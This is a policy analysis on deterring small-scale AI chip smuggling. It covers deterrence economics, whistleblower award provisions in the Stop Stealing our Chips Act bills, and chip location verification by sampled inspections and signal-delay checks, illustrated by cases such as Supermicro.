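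Shavell also compared two liability rules. Under strict liability, which applies whether or not someone was careful, people with very few assets take no precautions. Under a negligence rule, a careful person owes nothing, so even someone who couldn't pay for all the harm has good reason to be careful. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, which is much closer to strict liability. A small reseller who could be ruined whether or not he checks his customers might check them more thoroughly if proper checks protected him from a penalty. The comparison has little bearing on a broker who intends to smuggle, because he isn't being careless.

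Shavell's possible remedies include minimum asset requirements, compulsory insurance, liability for a company's owners or business partners, direct regulation, and prison. Each has drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement, for instance, shuts out small firms that would have behaved well. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines this problem in more detail. Compulsory insurance is a poor fit for smuggling because insurers are unlikely to cover a deliberate crime.

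### Evidence on certainty and severity

In the break-even model, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, even to someone who is indifferent to risk. Suppose the broker from the first example has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which gives him an expected profit of $152,000. Doubling both his fine and his prison term would reduce this to $64,000, assuming he could pay the fine. Doubling his chance of being caught would reduce it to $4,000, because he would lose his gain more often as well as being punished more often.

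Research on ordinary crime supports this. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) found that studies of police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest one. Chalfin and McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), also found much more evidence that crime responds to police than that it responds to the severity of sentences. They add that good legal jobs reduce crime. This should apply more to resellers than to professional smugglers.

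Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, describes the studies that he finds most convincing. The ones on severity used sudden differences in the punishment that similar people faced:

| Change in severity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's "three strikes" law, with 25 years or more for a third serious offence | People with two qualifying convictions, and people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | About 20% fewer arrests |
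| Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Adults and juveniles in Richmond, and other cities with similar trends | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the birthday | Very small and not statistically significant |

The California result is the largest, but it required the threat of decades in prison. In a separate survey, young men thought their risk of jail for car theft rose by 5 percentage points when they became adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they changed their behaviour.

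The evidence on certainty includes a randomised experiment in Minneapolis that roughly doubled police patrols at places with a lot of crime. Total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 percent. Another experiment compared ways of collecting overdue court fines and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term worked very well. Punishment evidently has to hurt, but it can be brief if it is nearly certain. The second experiment also applies to brokers who claim to have no money, since some people who seem unable to pay a fine find the money when the alternative is jail.

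According to Nagin, the evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is almost entirely about the chance of being caught. There is little evidence that raising the chance of conviction or imprisonment after an arrest deters anyone. Arrest itself can bring shame and job loss, whatever sentence follows. A licensed reseller would presumably fear that a great deal, but a broker whose friends are in the same trade may not.

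Nagin also thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from officers who are visibly present before a crime happens, and he finds limited evidence that arresting people afterwards deters others. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Smuggling resembles fraud because no patrol would see it, so the closest equivalent to a visible officer is a seller who asks probing questions before accepting an order.

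A later study gives more reason to think that detection after the event can deter. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, by Anker, Doleac and Landersø, examines a 2005 Danish reform that raised the share of charged people entering the police DNA database from 4 percent to almost 40 percent within months. It compares people charged shortly before and shortly after the reform. Being in the database reduced reoffending in the following year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 percent.

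DNA matches also help police solve more crimes, which raises recorded reoffending. To separate the two effects, Anker and colleagues looked at crimes that led to charges within three weeks, before a laboratory could normally process the evidence. A fall in those crimes had to come from deterrence. They estimated that a 1 percent increase in the chance of detection reduced crime by 2.7 percent over three years. The effects on reoffending were larger for first-time offenders, which is encouraging because many chip smugglers seem to have no record.

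If smugglers responded as strongly, raising the risk per shipment from 3 percent to 3.3 percent would prevent about a quarter of shipments, but that seems far too optimistic. The Danes in the study knew that the police had their DNA, while most smugglers have never been arrested and don't know when BIS hires more agents. The result is also hard to reconcile with the break-even formula. Registration raised the chance that police identified an offender by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which should deter only people who were already close to break-even. Many may have been close, or they may have overestimated what the database could do. Anker and colleagues mention television crime shows as a possible cause of such overestimates.

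The estimate also doesn't apply directly to enforcement budgets. Anker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a 1 percent increase in inputs such as police numbers reduced crime by 0.1 to 2 percent. The effect is smaller because 1 percent more police usually means less than 1 percent more detection. The same is probably true of BIS agents.

### Evidence from tax and corporate crime

Taxpayers and companies resemble resellers more than burglars do. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, by Boning, Hendren and colleagues, used randomly selected US tax audits to measure how much additional tax people paid in later years. It came to at least three times what the audit itself had raised, and the effect was fairly consistent across income levels.

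This is good evidence that checking someone's records can change his later behaviour even if he isn't sent to prison. But an audited taxpayer has to file again the next year under the same name. A reseller who wants to stay in business is in a similar position, so an inspection might well make him more careful. It might have less effect on the owner of a shell company, who can close it and register another, or on a broker, who may have no records to inspect.

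*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime to compare laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Only regulatory policy deterred companies significantly on its own, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect. This fits the idea that the chance of being checked matters more than the size of the fine, although most firms in these studies presumably expected to stay in business.

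Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on smugglers of export-controlled goods. The findings on certainty come from people as different as Danish burglars and American taxpayers, so the effect probably runs in the same direction for chip smugglers, though its size could be very different.

### Where the model could go wrong

The most obvious objection is that smugglers don't know the true probability of being caught. Tyler (2025) reviewed research on how people perceive the risk of punishment and concluded that their estimates of it often influence how much they break rules. Becker denied that the model requires "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". The model still works if *p* is the smuggler's own estimate, but then a government can raise the real risk without deterring anybody if smugglers' estimates don't change.

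Overconfidence can cancel much of the effect of enforcement. The partner in the $3.9 million scheme breaks even at a risk of 22 percent, so he should stay out if the true risk is 29 percent. But if he thinks he is twice as clever as the average smuggler and halves that figure, he will go ahead. Investigators would then have to raise the true risk above 44 percent to deter him.

The speed of punishment also affects perceptions. Tyler ranks certainty first in importance, speed second and severity third. Nagin is less sure about speed, since a person might rationally prefer to serve a prison term sooner. In chip cases, years can pass between the offence and the sentence. If the broker in the first example discounts his fine and prison term by 10 percent a year for three years, his break-even rises from 41 to 48 percent.

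Many offenders also know little about the law. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research institute, gives this as one reason why harsher sentences do so little to deter crime. Someone convicted of a wilful export violation must have known that he was breaking the law, but he may not have known the penalty. In the first example, the break-even is 60 percent for a broker who expects only a fine, but about 6 percent for one who has read a press release and expects the full 20 years. Ignorance can therefore increase deterrence as well as reduce it, and publicising the sentences that judges actually impose might make some smugglers bolder.

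Loyalty and pressure from associates are harder to fit in. A person may join a scheme because refusing would cost him a friend, a customer or a job. If refusing costs him *R*, he will take part up to a probability of:

(*G* + *R*) / (*G* + *K* + min(*F*, *W*) + *vM*)

An *R* of $10,000 barely changes the broker's break-even, but it raises the break-even for the warehouse worker paid $1,000 from 1.4 percent to 15 percent. So the people with the least to gain, who look easiest to deter, may be quite hard to deter if the organiser is also their landlord, employer or cousin.

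### Replacing the brokers who quit

Even if deterrence works on one broker, his customers still want chips and can look for another broker. This is the most serious problem for the approach, because the model describes one person's choice, while the policy goal is fewer smuggled chips.

The best evidence against full replacement comes from policing. Nagin cites a review of nine evaluations of extra policing at high-crime locations. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and the review found no material shift of crime to surrounding streets. Some studies found that crime fell nearby too. One experiment concerned drug markets, which are more like chip smuggling because customers there also look for a new seller when the old one disappears.

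These studies are weak evidence about chip smuggling. They mostly covered neighbouring streets, while a Chinese buyer can switch from a broker in Florida to one in Malaysia or Germany. Also, when a chip broker gives up, supply falls and the price premium can rise, whereas a burglar giving up doesn't raise the reward for other burglars. If that doubled the gain in the first example to $600,000, the break-even probability would rise from 41 to 58 percent, and someone who had sensibly turned down the work before might now accept it. BISI's risk analysis, *AI Chip Smuggling*, forecasts that networks will move to new countries and ship components instead of finished hardware.

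The people whose roles require the fewest skills should be the easiest to replace. An organiser can probably find another person to sign papers within days. It would take much longer to find a broker whom customers trust with millions of dollars in advance, or a reseller who can get Blackwell servers without raising suspicion. The fivefold markup on those servers suggests that newcomers aren't filling every gap. Deterring a trusted reseller may prevent many more shipments than deterring a shell company's owner, even if both moved the same number of chips.

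### Which terms matter most

To compare the terms, suppose the broker's $300,000 comes from five shipments with a 3 percent risk each, or about 14 percent overall. He again has $200,000, has none of his own money in the goods, and faces a possible year in prison. His expected profit is $196,000. The table ranks some changes that seem achievable, each considered separately.

| Change | Expected profit | Reduction |
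|---|---|---|
| Gain falls by half | $67,000 | $129,000 |
| Chance of being caught rises from 14% to 29% | $85,000 | $111,000 |
| He has to risk $500,000 of his own money | $126,000 | $70,000 |
| Prison term rises from 12 to 24 months | $163,000 | $34,000 |
| Fine rises further above his wealth | $196,000 | None |

The gain is the first term in the calculation and the one governments control least. Large legal sales might halve the gain on H200s but would reduce it much less on Blackwell chips. Controls can also raise the gain, and Epoch AI notes that the October 2023 tightening increased the incentive to smuggle. If a crackdown raised the chance of capture from 14 to 29 percent but also doubled the gain, the broker's expected profit would rise from $196,000 to $298,000.

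Detection is the most useful term for enforcement agencies. The table assumes that detection increases in line with the staff BIS has asked for, which is optimistic, but inspections could raise it further for some chips. According to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal from an AI policy think tank, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year. However, inspectors could discover that a chip is missing without catching whoever sold it, and a shell company may be gone by then.

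The risk of losing their own money ranks third among the deterrents, though for people who already finance their own shipments it can outweigh all the others. Longer prison sentences rank well below it, and studies of punishment severity suggest that even this rank may be too high. Raising a fine adds deterrence only up to the amount the smuggler can pay.

None of these changes alone makes the broker's expected profit negative, but combinations can, because a higher chance of capture makes every other loss more likely. An extra year in prison costs him $34,000 on average when his chance of capture is 14 percent, and $70,000 when it is 29 percent. At 29 percent, having to put up $500,000 himself would turn his expected profit into an expected loss of about $60,000.

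## Paying insiders to report violations

Smugglers usually need help to move servers. Someone at the supplier takes the order, a driver collects the crates, a warehouse worker may see the original labels, and a freight clerk handles paperwork that doesn't match the goods. A partner knows nearly all of the scheme, but even the part that each of these helpers knows can be enough to start an investigation. Most of the helpers earn little from the crime, so even a modest reward could exceed their pay.

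Rewards would threaten schemes with many helpers far more than those with few. Suppose a reward gives each insider a 2 percent chance of making a report that gets the organiser caught. The broker from the previous section expects to make $196,000 from five shipments, with a 14 percent chance of capture. The reward would cut his expected profit to $158,000 if he had three insiders and to $79,000 if he had ten. With 25, he should expect to lose about $57,000. The 2 percent is invented, but the pattern would hold at any similar figure. An organiser could respond by using fewer people or telling them less, though that would probably limit how many chips he can move.

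A reward is worth having only if it brings in reports that the authorities wouldn't otherwise get, and some people already report without payment. Someone reported the New Jersey warehouse in the Hao Global case, for example. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

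The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would have BIS pay people who report export-control violations. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026. Anyone could report a violation, including non-US citizens, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the Commerce Department. They must also provide it voluntarily, so a warehouse worker who talks only once agents question him would not qualify.

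People could report through a secure website or anonymously, including through a lawyer. To collect an award, however, they would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury, and the department could require their names. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the informer at least every 90 days. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, incorrectly gives this interval as 30 days.

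If the information leads to a fine under ECRA, the Secretary of Commerce may pay the informer between 10 and 30 percent of the amount collected. The share depends on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The Senate passed a substitute text that sets no minimum fine for these payments. IAPS lists a $1 million threshold among the Act's main features, but it was describing the 2025 bills.

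The bill generally denies awards to people who learned of a violation by doing compliance or audit work for the violator. A chip supplier's compliance officer who suspects a customer would apparently still qualify, because he works for the supplier. The bill also denies awards for information obtained by criminal means. Both rules have exceptions, for instance when an informer reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.

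Under the bill, a worker punished for whistleblowing could sue the employer in federal court. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and their legal costs. That could protect a clerk at an established freight company, but reinstatement is worth nothing at a shell company that has closed. The bill also restricts disclosure of an informer's identity, but in a scheme with four participants, the other three may be able to guess who it was.

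Fines from cases that depend on tips would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay the awards and the cost of handling reports. If no awards were outstanding, it would also pay for other enforcement work. BIS would cover the start-up costs from its existing budget.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which Representative Thomas Kean introduced in November 2025, differs in several ways that matter for small cases:

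| Provision | Senate bill as passed | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of awards | Secretary may pay | Secretary must pay |
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Award | 10–30% of the fine collected | Same |
| Cases brought by other agencies | No provision | Award at the Secretary's discretion |
| Oath required for an award | Yes | No |
| Worker punished after reporting only to his employer | Probably not protected | Protected |
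| Money the fund keeps at year end | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The Senate bill may not protect employees who report violations only inside their company, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Secretary. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in securities law to exclude a man who had reported only internally.

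Neither version is law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It adopted an amendment first, so some of the House terms in the table may have changed. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* showed no further action by early June. The House received the Senate bill in May and held it "at the desk", without sending it to a committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

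In December, House leaders put three other chip export bills into the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, does not list the whistleblower bill among them. If the whistleblower bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What a tip about a shell company would earn

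Because the award is a share of the money collected, it depends heavily on how much the violator can pay. Someone whose tip had led to Applied Materials' $252 million penalty could have received between $25 million and $76 million. IAPS calculates that if the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were fined $1 billion for allegedly supplying chips to Huawei, whoever discovered this could have earned $300 million. A tip about Hao Global, which had almost no assets, might have earned nothing, even though agents removed more than $30 million of goods from the warehouse.

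Forfeiture doesn't fill the gap, because both bills list it among the results the programme should reward but base their award formulas only on fines. The House bill counts a forfeiture if the net proceeds reach the fund, but it lists only fines as deposits into the fund. BIS might argue that the opening clause lets it pay for forfeitures anyway, but it would have no formula and no dedicated money for this. As the bills are written, an informer would almost certainly receive nothing for seized chips or cash.

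Suppose a shell company buys 100 H100s for $2.3 million, at Lenovo's price to Hao Global. BIS could fine the company up to $4.6 million, twice the value of the goods. A warehouse worker might report the chips before they leave, in which case agents seize them, or a week later, when they are already in China. The shell company pays nothing in either case, but BIS may be able to collect $200,000 by fining its owner too.

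| Shipment | Fine collected | Award under the Senate bill | Award if forfeited goods also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized | None | Nothing | $230,000–690,000 |
| Seized | $200,000 | $20,000–60,000 | $250,000–750,000 |
| Already in China | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Already in China | $200,000 | $20,000–60,000 | $20,000–60,000 |

A worker who reports smuggling in time to keep 100 chips out of China would get little for it under the Senate bill. BIS could raise his award from 10 percent towards 30 percent of the money it collects because his report was timely, but he would get nothing if BIS collected nothing.

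The House threshold applies to the fine imposed, not the amount collected, so it makes less difference here than it seems to. An uncollectable $4.6 million fine would meet it. But at $23,000 per chip, BIS couldn't fine someone more than $1 million for a single shipment of fewer than 22 chips. The threshold would also rule out an award based on a $5,000 criminal fine like Kiet Mai's. Under the Senate bill, the informer would get at most $1,500 from a fine of that size.

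An informer's reward can also depend on the charge. Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global's owner, pleaded guilty to smuggling, an offence under a different statute from ECRA. The Senate formula covers only fines under ECRA, so an informer could help convict a smuggler and get no share of the fine. The House provision on cases brought by other agencies would let the Secretary pay the informer something.

### Awards that don't depend on the violator's wealth

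The simplest fix is to count forfeited property when calculating awards. Customs law already allows the government to pay informers up to 25 percent of what it recovers from fines, penalties and forfeitures, with a limit of $250,000 per case. If the government keeps or destroys the goods instead of selling them, the award is based on their appraised value. A similar rule for chips would be practical, since the government could lawfully sell seized H100s to American buyers. The limit also seems sensible, because without one, an award of 30 percent of the value of the goods in the New Jersey warehouse would have been at least $9 million, probably far more than it takes to persuade someone to report them.

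The Justice Department has tried something similar for corporate crime. In August 2024 it began a three-year pilot programme that pays whistleblowers from forfeited assets, but only when the net forfeiture exceeds $1 million. That threshold would exclude many small chip shipments, so BIS would need a lower one.

An award based on forfeiture also gives informers a strong reason to report before the chips leave the country, because afterward there may be nothing left to forfeit. But such an award offers nothing for evidence about past shipments, which investigators often need to prove that a broker acted knowingly.

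A fixed award would cover those cases. BIS could pay, say, $50,000 for information that leads to a conviction or a seizure above a certain size, even if it collects no fine. Thirty awards a year would cost $1.5 million. According to IAPS, the median annual total of export penalties since fiscal 2011 is $29 million. The awards would take about 5 percent of that, in effect using fines from large companies to pay for tips about people with no money.

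The House bill's reserve suits this better than the Senate's rule, under which most of the surplus goes to the Treasury each year. But $100 million is more than three years of median penalties, and only penalties from cases that depend on tips would go into the reserve. BIS would probably need an appropriation at first, or permission to use penalties from other cases.

A $50,000 award would mostly attract hired helpers. It is fifty times the pay of a worker who gets $1,000 for a shipment, but only about a quarter of the $195,000 that one of four equal partners might make from a $3.9 million scheme. A partner has little reason to report the scheme unless he thinks it is about to fail, and by then he may care more about a lighter sentence. This isn't a serious flaw, because there are usually more helpers than partners.

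Paying informers sooner would also help. Under either bill, the informer has to wait until the government has investigated, imposed a fine and collected it. In Stanley Yi Zheng's case, the charges alone came two years after the tip. Paying part of the reward when agents seize the goods and the rest after a conviction would be much more attractive to a warehouse worker who may lose his job while he waits.

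### Results from existing programmes

Much of the Act's design comes from the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. IAPS credits that programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The programme has received reports from more than 130 countries, which is encouraging for chip cases, where many witnesses live abroad. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 whistleblowers a total of $255 million.

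These figures show that large rewards attract information, but they do not measure how much crime the rewards prevent. The SEC would have discovered some of the violations anyway. IAPS cites research suggesting that the programme reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance. However, it calls the programme's effect on violations "understudied" and draws only tentative conclusions.

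The findings probably apply best to licensed resellers and server makers, which have staff who might report them, money to pay a fine, and a compliance system they can improve. A shell company has none of these, so any deterrence has to come from its owner's fear that someone will report the smuggling. Rewards might increase that fear more cheaply than hiring new agents would, because a smuggler could easily hear that his driver can earn $50,000 by reporting him. The Senate bill requires the department to publicise the programme, which would help deter smugglers as well as recruit informers.

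The Treasury already has a programme that covers some of the same conduct. Its financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations under a law that Congress passed in 2020 and expanded in 2022. BIS has encouraged people with information about export violations to use the programme, according to IAPS. Small chip schemes often involve money from China, so some of them may well qualify.

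But the Treasury or the Justice Department has to take action, and a BIS penalty alone doesn't count. The law also requires penalties above $1 million and expressly excludes forfeiture from that total. Someone who reports a broker with few assets therefore faces much the same problem as under the new Act. FinCEN's programme is better suited to cases where a bank or a large trading company handled the money.

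### Objections to paying informers

A reward could attract false reports, or malicious ones from a rival reseller. The perjury requirement in the Senate bill partly addresses this. BIS could also ban people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and someone who knowingly lies loses the protection against retaliation. These measures wouldn't stop someone who wants to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the money, but that person can already email BIS anonymously.

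Workload is a harder problem, since BIS already has more leads than it can handle. If it received a tenth as many tips as the SEC did in fiscal 2024, excluding those from the two prolific senders, it would get more than four every working day. IAPS replies that insiders would provide better leads, with documents and context that save investigators time. It adds that BIS's budget has grown and that the fund could pay for investigations.

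The reply about quality is convincing when the tip comes from a partner with the group's messages, but less so when it comes from a stranger who has seen some boxes. The fund won't help much at first, because it has no money until BIS finishes a case and collects a fine. Both bills also require a formal investigation of every credible report, so a tip about six chips could take agents away from a case involving thousands. Letting BIS set a minimum shipment size, or combine related reports into one investigation, would reduce the strain.

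A percentage award may tempt an informer to delay reporting while shipments continue. If each shipment is worth $2.3 million, every additional one raises the maximum fine by $4.6 million and the informer's possible award by up to $1.38 million. The requirement that the information be new limits this temptation, because another insider could report first. BIS could also reduce the award for delay. The temptation exists mainly when the violator is rich. If a broker has only $200,000, another shipment doesn't increase what BIS can collect from him unless he keeps the profits within its reach.

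Some informers will have taken part in the crime. Neither bill explicitly excludes participants, although the ban on information obtained by criminal means could disqualify some of them. Neither offers immunity from prosecution, so a packer who claims an award may have to admit his own offence under oath. Excluding all participants would be a mistake, since they know the most. BIS could pay minor participants and refuse anyone who planned the scheme. Prosecutors would decide separately whether to charge them.

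People might also stage a violation to collect the award for reporting it. IAPS considers this very unlikely because the award comes out of a penalty the violator has paid, so the people involved would lose more than they gained. That argument holds for the current bills but not for a fixed award, because someone could set up a shell company with no assets, have an accomplice order a few chips through it, and report the violation for $50,000.

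An award based on forfeited goods is safer if the conspirators paid for the chips themselves, because they would lose all of the chips' value to gain at most 30 percent of it. But if a customer in China had paid in advance, a dishonest broker could have a friend report the shipment and share the award. He would risk prison, and customers who heard about it might stop trusting brokers with their money, which would be a good result for the US government. For fixed awards, BIS would need to investigate who started the scheme before paying, and keep the award below the value of the goods the tip helped it seize.

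## Checking where chips are after sale

Rewards produce cases only when an insider decides to talk. Officials can also look for diversion without a tip by checking whether chips are where their owners say they are. This check, called location verification, can range from an inspector's visit to a signal from the chip itself.

### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction *m* of a buyer's chips is missing, and the inspector picks *n* serial numbers at random from a list of everything the buyer received. The chance that at least one of those chips is missing is:

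chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 10 percent of a buyer's chips are missing, an inspector who checks 22 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The buyer's total hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so checking 22 works about as well for 1,000 chips as for 100,000.

| Share of chips missing | Random picks needed for a 90% chance of finding a gap |
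|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 37% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

The 37 percent row matches the share of Megaspeed's processors that Nvidia could not account for. If those chips were really gone, an inspector who checked five chips picked at random from a reliable list would probably have found at least one missing.

Getting a reliable list of a buyer's chips is harder than the arithmetic. The list has to come from the manufacturer or seller, because a dishonest buyer would leave out the missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS's records show what a company has received over time, not what it should have on site today. BIS requires regular inventory reports only from overseas data centres it has approved under a special programme.

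Small smugglers rarely keep most of their chips. A shell company usually ships everything it buys to someone else, so an inspector can expose it by asking to see a single chip. Choosing which buyers to visit is harder, because BIS does only about a thousand end-use checks a year across all kinds of goods.

If BIS picks serial numbers at random, small buyers are less likely to be checked than large ones. Suppose it drew 1,000 numbers a month from a register of a million chips. A data centre with 4,000 chips would have a 98 percent chance of a check in a given month, but a buyer with 40 chips would have only a 4 percent chance, or 38 percent over a year. A shell company could easily close before it was checked. BIS would do better to reserve some checks for buyers chosen at random regardless of size, with extra weight on new companies.

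### Why surprise matters

A buyer who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Suppose inspectors detect missing chips 90 percent of the time on surprise visits, but only 10 percent of the time when the buyer has a week to prepare. It would take 22 scheduled visits to have the same chance of detecting missing chips as one surprise visit. These rates are invented, but surprise would still help a lot if the real difference were half as large.

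Timing matters too, especially for short-lived companies. A shell company that opens in January and closes in March will never be inspected if inspectors come every December. If they come at random times instead, averaging one visit a year, the government pays for the same number of inspections, but the company has about a 22 percent chance of a visit before it closes.

Surprise inspections also make smuggling more expensive to hide. A smuggler who could be inspected at any time has to be ready to deceive inspectors all year, rather than for the one day of an expected annual visit. That takes money and probably more helpers, each of whom could report him.

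Unannounced visits abroad are harder to arrange. US officials have no authority to enter a warehouse in Malaysia, so they need the host government's consent or a clause in the sales contract that lets an auditor in. Even then, they may have to give a few hours' notice. That would still be far better than a week's notice, because a buyer whose chips are in Shenzhen couldn't bring them back within hours.

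### The Supermicro case

The Supermicro prosecution illustrates how a weak inspection can fail. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a former contractor whom the authorities called a "fixer". They allegedly sent servers through a company in Southeast Asia to customers in China, then showed inspectors dummy servers in their place.

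Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges and has left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

On 8 December, the US Department of Justice announced a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly used companies he owned to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). According to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Shao, Liaw and Chang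 are each charged with conspiring to violate ECRA, conspiring to smuggle, and conspiring to defraud the United States (Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026)). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

The new charges also affect estimates of how much smuggling small actors organise. Epoch AI lists Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but some of the same chips may be in both. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, the ten smaller cases would make up about 17 percent of the known computing power instead of 10 percent.

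The sampling formula shows why the inspectors gained nothing from counting 2,107 of the alleged dummies. If an inspector recognises a dummy with probability *s*, the formula becomes:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *m* × *s*)ⁿ

When *s* is zero, the result is zero no matter how many servers the inspector counts. If every server in the room was a dummy, testing one server with a method that recognised dummies 90 percent of the time would have had a 90 percent chance of exposing the scheme.

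An inspector therefore has to verify that a server works and that its chips are genuine. Each modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which the inspector can use to verify the chip's identity once the server is switched on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity with this cryptographic test. The chip's identity then has to match the seller's records. Inspectors should also know in advance who will show them around, and check those people's credentials on arrival.

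Even a perfect inspection shows only where the chips were that day. A buyer who passes could ship them elsewhere the following week, so buyers must still face the possibility of another visit.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Software can repeat the check far more often than an inspector can. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

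Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. The general rule is:

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

The chip is usually much closer to the server than the maximum distance its reply time allows, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Replies to several servers can narrow the area further. The result can still only identify the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, but export rules mostly depend on the country.

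Timing a chip's replies to a server is a more useful location check in some places than in others. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore comfortably rules out China. Taiwan is only about 130 km from the mainland at the closest point, so a chip there would have to reply to a nearby server in little more than a millisecond to rule out China on distance alone. Achieving this requires many more servers.

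A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because congestion or an indirect route can delay a signal from the next street. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could lengthen delays, or use an unusually fast connection to make a chip seem closer than it is, and that anyone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Someone who stole a chip's key could also have a different machine answer in its place.

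These weaknesses matter less against small smugglers than against a government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware checks should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than to be tamper-proof. A five-person reseller is unlikely to have a laboratory that can extract a key from a chip. Its customer in China might, but most customers presumably just want chips that work.

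### When a chip doesn't answer

A location check probably won't show that a smuggled chip is in China, because its new owner can keep it from contacting the landmark servers. The evidence of smuggling will usually be that the chip fails to check in. Chips also can't check in while they are in a crate or a warehouse, which is when small smugglers move them.

A chip may also be silent for innocent reasons. It may have failed, its owner may have switched it off, or it may be in a secure data centre with no outside connection. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which had to replace about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, around 4,500 out of a million chips would fail each year, too many for BIS to investigate individually.

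The pattern of missing reports is more informative for small buyers. A buyer with 40 chips should expect one failure every five or six years, so if all 40 stop reporting together, broken hardware is not the explanation. The cause could still be a power cut or a delayed installation. But if the buyer is a company that was unknown a year ago and none of its order ever comes online, that is a very good reason to call the company.

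An honest owner can usually resolve the question easily, because he can show someone the broken chip. The first step might be a request for an explanation, followed by a video call, a demand to see the chip and, if none of that works, a visit. BIS would also need to set a deadline for the first response from newly delivered chips. Otherwise, a smuggler could keep claiming that his servers were still in their boxes.

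### Methods that suit small buyers

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they think the government could introduce within about a year. They rate each method's effectiveness by how hard it would be for state-linked groups, businesses using shell companies, and firms set up to broker illegal sales to evade it. The ratings are based on their judgement rather than tests. The last column of the table below applies the methods to small buyers and resale.

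| Method | Rated effectiveness | Value against small buyers and resale |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Catches careless sellers, but smugglers can forge papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Reliable, but too expensive to use on most small buyers |
| Fixed cameras in data centres | Medium | Poor, since few small buyers would install them |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Good as a cheap first check |
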